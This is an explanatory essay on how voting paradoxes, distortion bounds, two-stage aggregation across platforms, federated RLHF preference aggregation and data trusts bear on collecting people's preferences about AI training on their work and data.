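A platform can also lose information by asking one question about several uses. Imagine a small society with five members, who each have a view on AI training, AI answers and research datasets. If they can vote only on whether to allow everything or refuse everything, each picks the package that agrees with them on more uses:

| Member | Training | AI answers | Research datasets | Vote on the package |
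|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow all |
| 2 | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow all |
| 3 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow all |
| 4 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse all |
| 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse all |
| Result | Refuse, 3 to 2 | Refuse, 3 to 2 | Refuse, 3 to 2 | Allow all, 3 to 2 |

The society allows every use when it votes on the package, though it would refuse each one in a separate vote. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly, 1989) uses the same pattern with two candidates and three political issues. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt presented the paradox in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned against mixing issues in a single contest.

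The separate votes do not necessarily show what the society wants. Refusing all three uses goes against members 1, 2 and 3 on two uses each, so a majority of the members would be on the losing side of most votes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this version of the problem, also in 1976. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) treats it as a tension between majorities on each topic and majorities between whole proposals. The example assumes that each member cares equally about all three uses. If member 1 cared far more about research datasets than about the other two, she would vote to refuse everything, and the paradox would disappear.

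The full reversal seems to be rare. Kelly drew 100,000 random sets of opinions for groups of different sizes. With three issues, the paradox appeared in about 1.5% of cases for five voters and 3.6% for 21 voters, and it became less common as he added issues. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts the probability below 2% for large electorates with three issues, and finds that a strict form of the paradox can't occur with two. Kelly's voters in effect tossed a coin on each issue, but real opinions about AI are often more lopsided.

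*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that the reversal can't happen if the majorities on the separate issues average at least three quarters. In that case, at most a quarter of all the members' answers go against the majority. A reversal would take more than a quarter, because more than half of the members would have to disagree with the majority on more than half of the issues. A society can therefore ask one question without much risk if its members overwhelmingly object to every use, but it should ask about each use if several of the votes are close.

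Even without a reversal, a package overrides some people. In the table, nine of the 15 individual answers are refusals, so "allow all" contradicts nine answers and "refuse all" contradicts six. A robots.txt line that keeps a crawler out entirely is also a package.

Separate votes can also produce a combination that no voter wants. If members 4 and 5 left the society, the other three would allow each use by two to one, and so allow every use, although none of them wants that. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe the same problem in elections for several offices, where nobody may have voted for the winning combination.

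This matters most when the answers depend on each other. Suppose the three remaining members agree that the society should always hold back at least one of three uses, so that it has something left to sell. Each member's own answers follow this principle, but the majority result allows all three uses. Grandi (2014), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that majority voting avoids such contradictions if the principle can be split into rules that each involve at most two questions. "Anyone who allows training must also allow search" is such a rule, because if every member follows it, a majority that allows training also allows search. "Hold back at least one of three uses" can't be split this way, so the society would have to vote on whole combinations or check its results against the principle.

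### How strongly people feel

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the concept of distortion to measure what a vote can cost by ignoring preference intensity. Each person gives each option a value that shows how much she would benefit from it. The voting rule sees only the order of the options and not the values. Distortion compares the best option with the one that the rule picks, in the worst possible case:

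distortion(f) = sup [ maxⱼ W(j) / W(f(r)) ]

Here f is the voting rule, r is the set of rankings it receives, and W(j) is the welfare of option j, meaning the sum of everyone's values for it. The fraction divides the welfare of the best option by the welfare of the option the rule selects. "Sup" means the highest value the ratio can reach or approach, over all groups of people and all values that fit their rankings. In the standard version, each person's values add up to one, so nobody counts for more by having larger values overall.

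Suppose that 100 photographers vote on AI training. For 51 of them, allowing it is worth 0.55 and refusing it 0.45. The other 49 value allowing it at 0 and refusing it at 1. The platform allows training by 51 votes to 49. The total values are:

Allow: 51 × 0.55 = 28.05

Refuse: 51 × 0.45 + 49 × 1 = 71.95

The majority has picked the option with less than 40% of the welfare that the other would have produced, a ratio of about 2.6.

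The ratio worsens as the majority shrinks and its preference weakens. If 501 of 1,000 photographers value allowing training at 0.501, and the other 499 value it at 0, the ratio is 2.98. It can approach 3 but never exceed it. The winning option has the support of at least half of the n voters, each of whom values it at 0.5 or more, so it is worth at least n/4. All the values add up to n, so the losing option is worth at most 3n/4, three times as much. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) uses an even split to show that no rule can reliably do better from rankings alone unless it chooses at random. The bound applies when everyone votes directly, and it can be higher when groups answer first.

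The possible loss grows with the number of options. When n people choose among m options by plurality, the winner is the first choice of at least n/m people, each of whom values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m², while no option can be worth more than n. With three options, the best option can be worth at most 9 times as much as the winner. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no rule without an element of chance can improve on plurality's m² growth. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* that there is no bound without a limit on people's values.

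Conditional use, the compromise in the first example, beat both alternatives, but it looks less secure now because the rankings don't show how much people liked it. If the 75 photographers who ranked it second valued it almost as highly as their first choice, it could be worth up to 62.5 out of a possible 100. If they thought it was nearly worthless, and the other 25 only just preferred it, it could be worth as little as 8.3, while refusal would be worth about 48. Borda's rule can select an option that almost everyone ranks second and almost nobody values, which is why its distortion has no upper limit, even though the rule seems fairer than plurality.

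These are worst cases and don't predict what a typical vote will lose. Alipour and Goyal get a more hopeful result by assuming that people make mistakes, especially when they hardly care which option wins. In their model, the probability that a person ranks one option above another is 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more she values the first option and β is how accurately people's votes reflect their values. If β is 5 in the vote that went 51 to 49, each of the 51 lukewarm supporters has only a 62% chance of voting to allow training, while the 49 objectors almost always vote against it. On average, about 32 people vote to allow it and 68 to refuse, so the option with more welfare wins. In this model, the distortion of Borda's and Copeland's rules has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of options, while plurality's can grow as options are added.

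This offers a platform only limited reassurance, because the errors in the model are random and tend to cancel out, while a preselected setting moves careless users in one direction.

Asking people for numbers wouldn't solve the problem either. Once the 51 learned that the platform added up the values, they would have a reason to report 1 for allowing and 0 for refusing, and the total would again be 51 to 49. Adding up values also assumes that one person's 0.55 means the same as another's. A photographer who would lose her income and one who finds AI pictures tasteless might both report a 1 for refusing. Sen adds that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. A policy can have the highest total and still place nearly all of its burden on a few people.

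### Sen's paradox

If each picture could carry its photographer's own answer, most of these losses would disappear. In the first example, all 100 photographers would get their first choice, instead of 40 at most. Nobody in the table of five members would get an answer they disagreed with. In the vote on training, the 51 supporters would each get 0.55 and the 49 objectors 1, for a total of 77.05, which is higher than under either collective policy. These figures assume people care only about what happens to their own work.

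In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) starts from the common complaint that majority rule is illiberal because it lets other people decide matters that should be a person's own. His result is easiest to see with two people. Suppose a developer has room for one more portfolio in a training set and could use Ana's, Ben's or neither. Ana dislikes AI training and would prefer neither. If the developer must use one, she would rather it were hers, because she thinks a model trained on Ben's glossy advertising work would do more damage to the trade. Ben likes AI and wants the developer to use Ana's portfolio, which he thinks is better. Using his own is his second choice, and using neither is his last.

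If Ana and Ben each decide about their own work, Ana chooses using neither portfolio over using hers, and Ben chooses using his over using neither. But both would rather have Ana's portfolio used than Ben's. So using Ben's beats using neither, which beats using Ana's, which beats using Ben's, forming another circle. Sen proved that no rule can give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, follow every unanimous preference, and avoid such circles for all possible preferences.

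Critics object that Sen has misdescribed liberty. On one view, Ana's right allows her to withhold her portfolio but doesn't rank outcomes for society. She withholds it, Ben offers his, and the developer uses Ben's. Their choices settle what happens, but both would still have preferred the developer to use Ana's. They could agree that she will offer her portfolio and he will withhold his, if Ana trusted Ben to do so.

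The circle arises because Ana and Ben each have preferences about the other's work. A system of individual signals leaves those preferences out, since Ana can't use her metadata to state a preference about Ben's pictures. Many people would say this is right, because Ben's portfolio is none of her business. Arrow thought that deciding which preferences count was itself a value judgment. He pointed out that his formal method gave no way to distinguish a person's dislike of factory smoke on their land from their distaste for other people's religion.

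### Why choose collectively at all?

The effort of collecting individual answers is a better reason to set a default for people who haven't answered than to override people who have. Caragiannis and Procaccia explain that finding the option with the highest total welfare requires everyone to report all their values, while a vote needs much less communication but may choose a worse option. For AI signals, though, a photographer could answer for her whole account in a few seconds.

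Bargaining is a better reason to act together. Suppose a developer needs any 60 of 100 portfolios, and each photographer would accept €5 rather than sell nothing. If they negotiate separately, the developer can turn to others when one asks for more, and pay each little more than €5. If all 100 hold out for €50, it must pay that or go without. A photographer who would accept €5 on her own may well prefer a joint refusal, but she can't express that through her individual signal.

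A group can bargain without speaking for everyone. If 41 photographers held out together, the developer could buy only 59 portfolios, one fewer than it needs. But the other 59 could sell first, and the developer would then need only one portfolio from the 41. This helps explain why collecting societies prefer a complete repertoire, but it doesn't show that they should include people who object.

One person's permission can affect other people, and individual signals can't address that. If 60 of 100 photographers allow training on their pictures, the resulting model can still compete for work with the 40 who refused. Their refusals protect their own pictures, but to prevent that competition they would need a policy that also covers the other 60. That doesn't mean they are entitled to one. A photographer who gives her pictures to magazines for free also takes work from her rivals, and few people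 would let them stop her. The case for a shared rule is stronger when data about one person reveals something private about another.

A shared answer is unavoidable when the result must be the same for everyone. Three composers who own a song together can't have it both in and out of a training set. A platform needs some policy for users who never respond. Members who sign one licence must agree on one price, and the developer of a single chatbot has to decide how it will answer everyone.

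The hardest cases are those in which each person owns her contribution but everyone shares the result. Suppose 100 people speak a small language, and recordings of any ten are enough to train a model that imitates it. If each speaker decides separately, ten can get the model built whatever the other 90 want, whereas giving everyone a veto lets one person block it. Because the outcome affects them all, the community has to decide how many people must agree before anyone builds the model. It doesn't have to decide whose recordings are used, because each speaker can still withhold her own.

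## How much more is lost when groups answer first?

A direct vote counts all photographers' answers together. AI preference signals often come instead from platforms and collecting societies, each of which issues one answer for its members, and outsiders see only those answers. Combining the group answers into a single decision is called two-stage aggregation. The second stage can reverse what most people want, even when every group reports its own majority honestly.

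### Five platforms

Suppose that five platforms have 20 users each and ask them about AI training:

| Platform | Users who would allow | Users who would refuse | Platform's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 9 | Allow |
| B | 11 | 9 | Allow |
| C | 11 | 9 | Allow |
| D | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| E | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| Total | 33 | 67 | Allow, 3 to 2 |

The number of people who get an answer they didn't want depends on who is bound by which vote:

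| Decision | Result | People misrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's signal covers only her own work | 33 allow, 67 refuse | 0 |
| Each platform's majority binds its own users | A, B and C allow, D and E refuse | 27 |
| A majority of all users binds everyone | Refuse | 33 |
| A majority of platforms binds everyone | Allow | 67 |

Separate platform policies misrepresent fewer people than a direct majority vote, and they can never misrepresent more, because a platform that follows its own majority overrules only the minority of its users. The damage comes from combining the five platforms' answers. The 40 refusals on D and E produce only two votes, though 22 would have been enough to win both platforms, and the 27 refusals on the other platforms produce none.

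Here, a third of the users decide for everyone. With many large platforms, just over a quarter can decide, since they need only a bare majority of users on a bare majority of platforms. If the platforms voted in national associations, which then voted in a European one, just over an eighth could be enough.

*The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) gives the 2016 US presidential election as a real case of a reversal, in which the candidate with fewer votes wins. Donald Trump won with 46.1% of the vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2%, because the final tally combined the results of the states. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts the chance of a reversal between two candidates at 12.5% for three equally large groups, if every possible split within each group is equally likely. Platforms' users don't divide that neatly, so the figure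 is only a sign that reversals need not be rare.

### Who combines the answers?

Nobody has to combine website signals into one answer, because each platform can allow or refuse training separately. But researchers or regulators combine them when they count sites to find out what the public wants. In the example, that count would show 60% of platforms allowing training, although only 33% of users want to allow it. Lawenda's national opt-out rates are also counts of sites. They describe what crawlers find, but they give a platform whose file covers thousands of artists the same weight as a one-person shop.

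Developers also combine answers when they train one model for everyone. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedBiscuit, a method for people who don't want to send their preferences to a central server. Each user compares pairs of responses on her own device. The server sorts users with similar preferences into an odd number of equally large groups, and each group trains a selector, a model that predicts which of two responses its members would prefer. For each new pair, the developer trains the chatbot to favour the response that most selectors pick. A selector that barely favours one response counts as much as one that strongly favours the other. Companies that sell preference data can also combine answers at an early stage, by settling disagreements between annotators before they deliver the labels.

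Grouping similar people makes a reversal less likely. If the 100 users were sorted by their views on training, three groups would be entirely against it, one entirely for it, and one split 13 for and 7 against. Refusal would win three groups to two. However, FedBiscuit's selectors judge every kind of response, and people who agree about tone may disagree about politics.

A developer may not need one answer for everyone, since a chatbot can respond differently to different users. Suppose half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. If everyone gets the same response, the average value is 0.5, but if each half gets the response it prefers, the average is 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns to tailor responses this way from one comparison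 per user, even when users belong to several groups at once.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice was worth 1.08 times as much as what the method served, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups. The method can't help a photographer who objects to a model training on her picture, because the picture is either in the training data or not. It also requires the developer to know which groups a user belongs to.

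### How large the loss can be

Counting misrepresented people ignores how much they care. To include that, Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris calculated the distortion of two-stage voting, the worst-case ratio of the best option's welfare to the winner's. They started with groups that know exactly how much each member values every option. Each group picks the option with the highest total, and the option that wins the most groups wins overall. If everyone is in one pool, this rule always finds the best option, so its distortion is 1. With k equally large groups and m options, it is:

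1 + mk/2

The formula assumes that each person's values add up to one, that every group has the same weight, and that the rules don't involve chance.

Suppose each group has s members. The winning option came first in at least one group, where it must be worth at least as much as the average option, s/m. It may be worth nothing to anyone else. The best option can be worth almost s/m in that group, s in one group that it wins, and almost s/2 in each of the other k − 2 groups, where another option narrowly beats it. Its total value then approaches s/m + ks/2, which is 1 + mk/2 times the winner's value. A winner that came first in more groups would also be worth more, so the ratio can't be higher.

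Suppose the five platforms are choosing among six licensing policies. Users of the first platform lean only slightly towards policy 1, so each policy is worth about a sixth to each of them. Users of the second want only policy 2. On each of the other three platforms, users divide their value almost equally between policy 2 and a local favourite, which they slightly prefer. Five policies win one platform each, and a tie-break selects policy 1. Policy 1 is worth about 3.3 in total, while policy 2 is worth about 53.3, or 16 times as much. Someone who saw only the five winners couldn't know that policy 2 was a close second choice for 60 people.

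The formula greatly overstates the possible loss for a yes-or-no signal, because examples like this one need more options than groups. For two options and five platforms, it gives a ratio of 6. But an answer that wins three platforms of 20 is worth at least 30 of the 100 available points, so the other answer is worth at most 70, and the ratio can't exceed about 2.3.

Groups usually know much less than this model assumes. If each member names only a favourite, the distortion rises to 1 + 3m²k/4, or 136 for the six policies.

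A better second stage can't recover much of this loss. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2023) covers every way of combining group winners that doesn't involve chance. Even if the groups know exact values, the distortion grows in proportion to km, provided each group picks an option whenever all its members like it best. If the groups know only rankings, it grows in proportion to km². The combining rule receives only one name from each group, so it can't distinguish a winner that people barely preferred from one they badly wanted.

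### Results with real ratings

Typical losses seem to be much smaller. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris used the Jester dataset, in which about 70,000 people rated jokes. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100 people who had rated the eight most-rated jokes. They rescaled each person's ratings to add up to one and divided the people into groups at random. When each group voted for its favourite joke, the average ratio of the best joke's welfare to the winner's was 3.71% higher with five groups than with one pool, and 6.44% higher with 25 groups. In the 2023 follow-up, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris ran similar simulations with groups of equal size and found a smaller effect, with the ratio rising from 1.049 in one pool to 1.067 with 25 groups.

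Unlike the users of a platform, random groups tend to resemble the whole population. A portfolio site for illustrators and a host for online shops probably attract people with different views on AI training. The 2019 study therefore included a harsher test, in which the researchers tried 100 random divisions of each sample and kept the worst. With those divisions, the ratio was almost five times as high as with a single pool.

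That result is hard to reconcile with the follow-up, where a rule that picked jokes almost at random had a ratio of only about 1.17. The average joke must have been worth about 86% as much as the best one, and a joke worth only a fifth as much could hardly have won a group. The experiments provide evidence that the loss is small when groups are alike, but little evidence about its size when groups differ.

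### When people prefer what is closest to them

These bounds grow with the number of options because people's values can follow almost any pattern. Other researchers place people and options in a space where each person prefers the closest option. Distortion then compares the winner's average distance from everyone with the lowest average distance of any option.

Suppose "allow" and "refuse" are one unit apart on a yes-or-no signal. The 33 users who would allow training are almost halfway between them, slightly closer to "allow", and the other 67 are exactly at "refuse". The users' distances to "refuse" add up to about 16.5 and their distances to "allow" to about 83.5, so the majority of platforms has picked the option with about five times the total distance. With many large platforms, just over a quarter of the users can decide the outcome, and the ratio can approach 7. In a direct majority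 vote, it can't exceed 3.

The best guarantees for any number of options show a similar gap:

| Information and method | One pool | Groups first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances, no chance | 1 | 3 |
| Rankings, no chance | 3 | Between 7 and 11 |
| Rankings, random choice among group winners | Not applicable | 5 − 2/k |
| Rankings, chance at both stages | Between 2.112 and 2.1441 | About 3 |

The first row shows the loss from grouping alone. In *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021) proved that two stages can lead to a distortion of 3 even when every group knows its members' exact positions. They also showed that if the rule within groups has distortion α and the rule that combines the groups has distortion β, the whole process has distortion of at most α + β + αβ. The best rules they could use had distortions of 3 and 2, which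 gives the upper limit of 11.

*Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) narrows the range for some other measures of cost but not for this one. It does prove that choosing a group winner at random reduces the limit to 5 − 2/k, or 4.6 for five platforms. The figures for a single pool come from two newer papers. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) gives 3 as the best possible figure without randomness and 2.112 as a lower limit with it, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) gives the upper limit.

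### Weighting groups by size

All five platforms in the example are the same size, so weighting them by size wouldn't change the result. But if one platform has 980 users and two others have 10 each, then without weights, six users on each of the small platforms can decide for all 1,000 people. With weights proportional to size, a yes-or-no answer always needs the support of at least a quarter of all users.

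Proportional weights aren't always the best choice, however. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) looks for weights that keep the result close to a referendum of the whole population, and allows for people in the same group tending to vote alike. If each user votes as if by tossing a coin, a platform with 10,000 users will typically have a majority of about 80 votes, and one with 100 users a majority of about 8. The larger platform should therefore get only about ten times the weight, though it has 100 times as many users. If the users of each platform share a leaning, majorities grow in proportion to the number of users, and so should the weights.

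### Choosing at random

Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris found a way to eliminate the effect of grouping. Their method chooses a platform with probability proportional to its size, then chooses one of its users at random and adopts her first choice. Every user is as likely to be chosen as in a single pool, however the groups are arranged.

In the five-platform example, this allows training with a probability of 33% and misrepresents 44 people on average. Drawing a platform and adopting its majority answer allows training with a probability of 60% and misrepresents 53 people on average. Both methods misrepresent fewer people than a majority vote among platforms (67) but more than a direct vote (33). Results for the joke ratings were similar. Grouping hardly affected the random rules, but those rules did worse on average than ordinary voting.

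Few photographers would accept a policy chosen by lottery anyway. Random draws are more useful for measuring opinion, because if a researcher samples users instead of sites, on average 33% of the sample will want to allow training.

### Reporting the split

The most effective remedy is for each platform to report how many users chose each answer as well as which answer won. Anyone can then add up the five splits and get 33 to 67, the same result as a direct vote. This also works with more than two options, since first choices, Borda points and head-to-head tallies can all be added across groups. It doesn't show how much people care about their preferences unless the platforms also ask.

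Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small language model on this kind of fuller report. They used international survey data and treated each country as a group. Each country's local model predicted what share of its people would choose each answer, rather than naming one winner, and scored the language model's output against those shares. They compared several ways of combining the scores, including a plain average and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries for which the model has done badly.

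The paper recommends the adaptive rule, but its advantage over the plain average was small and inconsistent. In one test of how well the model ranked answers, the adaptive rule's mean score was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for the plain average. For the worst-served country, the plain average did slightly better, at 0.47 to 0.45. Both rules start from one score per country, whatever its population, so even with fuller reports, someone must still decide how much each group should count.

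Detailed reports can also expose people's answers. If platform D reports 0 to 20, everyone knows how each of its users answered. A small platform could round its figures or pool them with those of other platforms, while a large one can usually publish exact numbers safely. Reports should also separate users' choices from default settings. If eight of platform A's 11 permissions were defaults that users never changed, the recorded choices would be nine to three against training.

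## Would data trusts represent people better?

In a data trust, trustees manage many people's data or data rights and owe those people a duty of loyalty. The photographer's platform owes her no such duty when it writes its robots.txt file. A collecting society has to act in its members' interests, but members who dislike its AI policy usually have no rival society to join. Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) proposed a system in which people could choose among many trusts, each with its own terms.

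They wrote mainly about personal data, such as medical records and social media activity. But trusts commonly hold intellectual property too, so a photographer could in principle put the right to license her pictures into a trust.

### What members hand over and what trustees owe them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the data an organisation holds about them, to move some of it elsewhere and, in certain cases, to have it erased. Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations said they had never received an access request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years.

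Members of a data trust would pool these rights, and the trustees would exercise them for everyone. The trustees might send members' medical data to researchers whose work fits the trust's terms, or tell an advertiser to delete their data. The data could stay where it is, because the trustees need only the power to decide what happens to it. On a social network, a member would name her trust instead of reading and accepting the terms of service, and the network would apply the terms the trustees had negotiated. The trust's name would work much like an AI preference signal, except that she would have picked the policy behind it.

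Trustees are fiduciaries, who have stricter duties than most professionals. An ordinary duty of care only requires reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Trustees have to put the members' interests first and avoid any conflict with their own. They can draw a salary but can't otherwise profit from the trust. If a member sues, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally and prudently, and a court can enforce the trust's terms.

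The trustees therefore have to be independent of the companies that use the data. Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed that online companies should accept fiduciary duties to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company can't be loyal to its users while it tries to maximise its shareholders' profit from their data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. By the same reasoning, a platform that sells AI licences couldn't be the photographer's trustee.

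Some lawyers doubted that a data trust was possible. A report for the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, concluded that data isn't property and so can't be the subject of a trust. Delacroix and Lawrence replied that a trust holds rights rather than things. Trustees often hold bank accounts, for example, and a bank account is only a right to receive money from the bank. They were more concerned that the GDPR lets people authorise a nonprofit to lodge complaints and go to court for them, but not to exercise their rights of access, portability or erasure. They thought new legislation would be needed before trustees could exercise those rights.

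### Many trusts instead of one

One trust might share health data freely with researchers, another might try to earn as much as possible for its members, and a third might minimize risk. Members could switch trusts when their views changed. Each trust's terms would also set how much the trustees decide for themselves. A trust could require them to consult members continually, which would make them more like Pitkin's delegate than the word "trustee" suggests.

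Suppose that, of 1,000 photographers, 550 want to refuse AI training on their work, 250 want a fee and 200 would allow it for free. A single society that refuses for everyone overrides 450 of them. Three trusts, one for each policy, could give all 1,000 what they want. No voting rule could do this for a single society, because the improvement comes from letting people join others who agree with them.

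However, splitting people among several trusts also weakens their bargaining position. In the earlier bargaining example, a developer needed any 60 of 100 portfolios. If five trusts hold 20 each, the developer can do without any two of them, so each trust has a reason to sell before the others. A trust can block the purchase alone only if it has at least 41 members, and at most two trusts can be that large. Delacroix and Lawrence expect that a successful trust would control more data and so deliver more to its members. If they are right, people would have a reason to join the largest trust even if a smaller one suited their values better.

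### Mediators, cooperatives and EU intermediaries

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed a similar idea, which they called mediators of individual data, in Harvard Business Review's *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*. Xische's *The Bold Idea Behind Data Dignity* describes these as bodies similar to unions, larger than an individual but smaller than a nation, that would handle requests for their members' data and the payments. Lanier and Weyl emphasise pay more than Delacroix and Lawrence do, although members could still choose a free service instead of money.

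In a data cooperative, the members run the organisation themselves. In *A View Of The Future Of Our Data*, published in Noema, Matt Prewitt imagines a future version called "data coalitions", which the law requires members to control fully through direct or delegated votes. Members who lose a vote can accept the result or move to another coalition.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates "data intermediation services". These connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. The Spanish government's *Data intermediation services providers* notes that the definition includes services for exercising people's data rights. Data cooperatives are one of the three types of service the Act covers. Intermediaries may charge for their work but can't sell the data or build their own products with it. According to the European Commission,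 they must also be legally separate from any other business their owner runs, and their prices can't depend on whether a customer uses that other business.

| Model | Whose side it takes | How people control it |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Its members' | Choosing the terms, suing the trustees, switching |
| Mediator of individual data | Its members' | Joining and leaving |
| Data cooperative | Its members' | Voting and leaving |
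| EU data intermediary | Mostly neutral | Deciding whether to share |

Neutrality requires less of an intermediary than loyalty does. A neutral marketplace can treat both sides fairly without telling the photographer that the price is too low. Under the Act, however, services that help individuals exercise their rights must act in those individuals' best interests.

### How many intermediaries are there?

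The European Commission originally forecast 100 to 150 intermediaries, but only 27 had registered by November 2025, according to its analysis of the Act. A copy of the public register from May 2026 lists 33, of which 12 are French and 10 Dutch. Many of them serve companies. The Spanish firm Beyond the Scope, for instance, collects and checks documents about people's jobs, taxes and debts so that lenders can use them, according to datos.gob.es (2026). Two French entries have "DataTrust" in their names, but that doesn't make them trusts in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense.

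A separate register covers "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people donate for the public good. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reported that only one had registered by May 2025.

Governments bear some of the blame. The Commission opened proceedings against 18 member states in May 2024 because they hadn't told it which authority would supervise intermediaries, and six still hadn't done so in November 2025. But the intermediaries also struggled to make money. Half of the respondents in one consultation said having to set up a separate company was especially burdensome, and almost all businesses complained that they couldn't find a sound financial model without selling additional services. The rules that make intermediaries trustworthy also prevent them from making money in the easiest ways. Data trusts would have the same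 problem, since their trustees can't profit from the data either.

In November 2025, the Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed making registration voluntary and dropping the requirement that intermediaries operate through a separate company. The Commission conceded that this could reduce oversight and users' trust. It also estimated that lower costs would attract 21 to 36 more intermediaries, but it calculated this from a baseline of 150, the top of its old forecast. Only 27 existed, so the same percentage increases would add four to six.

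The Act remains in force for now. The package would merge it into another law, the Data Act (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text can begin once Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament may take time to do so, since its camps were reportedly still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

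Another part of the package, which would let companies train AI on personal data more easily, may matter more to data trusts. Campaign groups have called the change a blanket permission. A developer that doesn't need anyone's consent has little reason to negotiate with trustees who can withhold it.

### How one person's data reveals another

There is a deeper argument for data trusts than convenience, and it applies even to people who can manage their own rights. Prewitt, whom P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions* quotes, points out that data about one person can be used to make predictions about the people around her, so "whenever one person discloses or withholds it, countless others are affected".

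Genes are the clearest case. If a man uploads his DNA to a genealogy site, he also reveals part of his sister's, even if she refuses to share her own. The site may show that they have different fathers, which she might not want to know or want others to know.

A small model shows how much one person's refusal is worth. Suppose a developer wants to predict a trait of Ana's, such as her risk of an illness. The trait has a variance of 1, which measures the developer's uncertainty before it has any data. Ben has the same trait, and the correlation between his and Ana's is 0.8. The data about each person equals their trait plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1.

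Ben's data has a total variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.8 with Ana's trait. The best prediction of Ana from his data removes the squared covariance divided by the variance of the data:

0.8² / 2 = 0.32

This leaves 0.68 of the uncertainty about Ana. If the developer then gets her data as well, the same rule gives a further reduction of:

0.68² / (0.68 + 1) ≈ 0.275

| Data the developer has | Uncertainty about Ana removed |
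|---|---|
| Neither person's | 0 |
| Ben's only | 0.32 |
| Ana's only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.595 |

Ana's refusal protects half of what there is to know about her trait if Ben hasn't shared his data, but only a little over a quarter once he has. His sharing removes much of her reason to refuse, and a developer that sees her agree may take it as a sign that she doesn't care about privacy.

### What this does to prices

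In *Too Much Data* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues model a platform that buys data from people who value their privacy. Each person's data reveals information about the others, which lowers the price the others will accept for their own, so people end up sharing too much.

Suppose that Ana and Ben each lose €100 of privacy if a developer removes all the uncertainty about them, and proportionally less if it removes part. Ana would want €50 for her data if Ben kept his. If she expects Ben to sell, selling costs her only another €27.50, and he reasons the same way about her. The developer can therefore buy both people's data for about €55, although they each lose €59.50 of privacy, or €119 together. If removing all the uncertainty about one person is worth €80 to the developer, and removing part is worth proportionally less, the data is worth about €95 to it. The sale goes ahead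 even though the total privacy loss exceeds the data's value to the developer by about €24.

A trust that represented both of them would count the whole €119 and refuse. This is the best argument for collective control, because it applies even when people are careful and well informed. Ana and Ben each make a sensible decision, and both end up worse off. In Sen's paradox, they had opinions about each other's portfolios, whereas here Ben's sale reduces Ana's own privacy.

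A data trust may not protect Ana if Ben can leave it. With the same numbers, the developer can offer Ben €51, which is more than the €50 of privacy he gives up by selling alone. Ana then loses €32 of privacy and gets nothing. The developer still profits, because what it learns about the two of them is worth about €66 to it. The same thing can happen if Ben and Ana belong to different trusts, since his can sell while hers refuses. Freedom to choose among trusts therefore undermines protection for people whose data overlaps, although it helps people whose data concerns only themselves.

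Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They proposed a mediator that alters data before passing it on, so that what one person shares reveals nothing about the others. In the example, the mediator could subtract 0.8 times Ana's data from Ben's, which leaves a figure that has no correlation with Ana's trait. But the mediator needs Ana's data to do this, so she has to trust it. The altered figure also removes only about 6% of the uncertainty about Ben, compared with 50% for his original data, because it is hard to say much about one of two very similar people without describing the other.

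In *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Tan Gan studied a profit-seeking intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it to a market where companies and consumers can both use it. Because each consumer's data helps predict the others, the intermediary can pay less for it. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary captures the total value of the information. It hides consumers' identities only if this increases the combined gains of everyone in the market.

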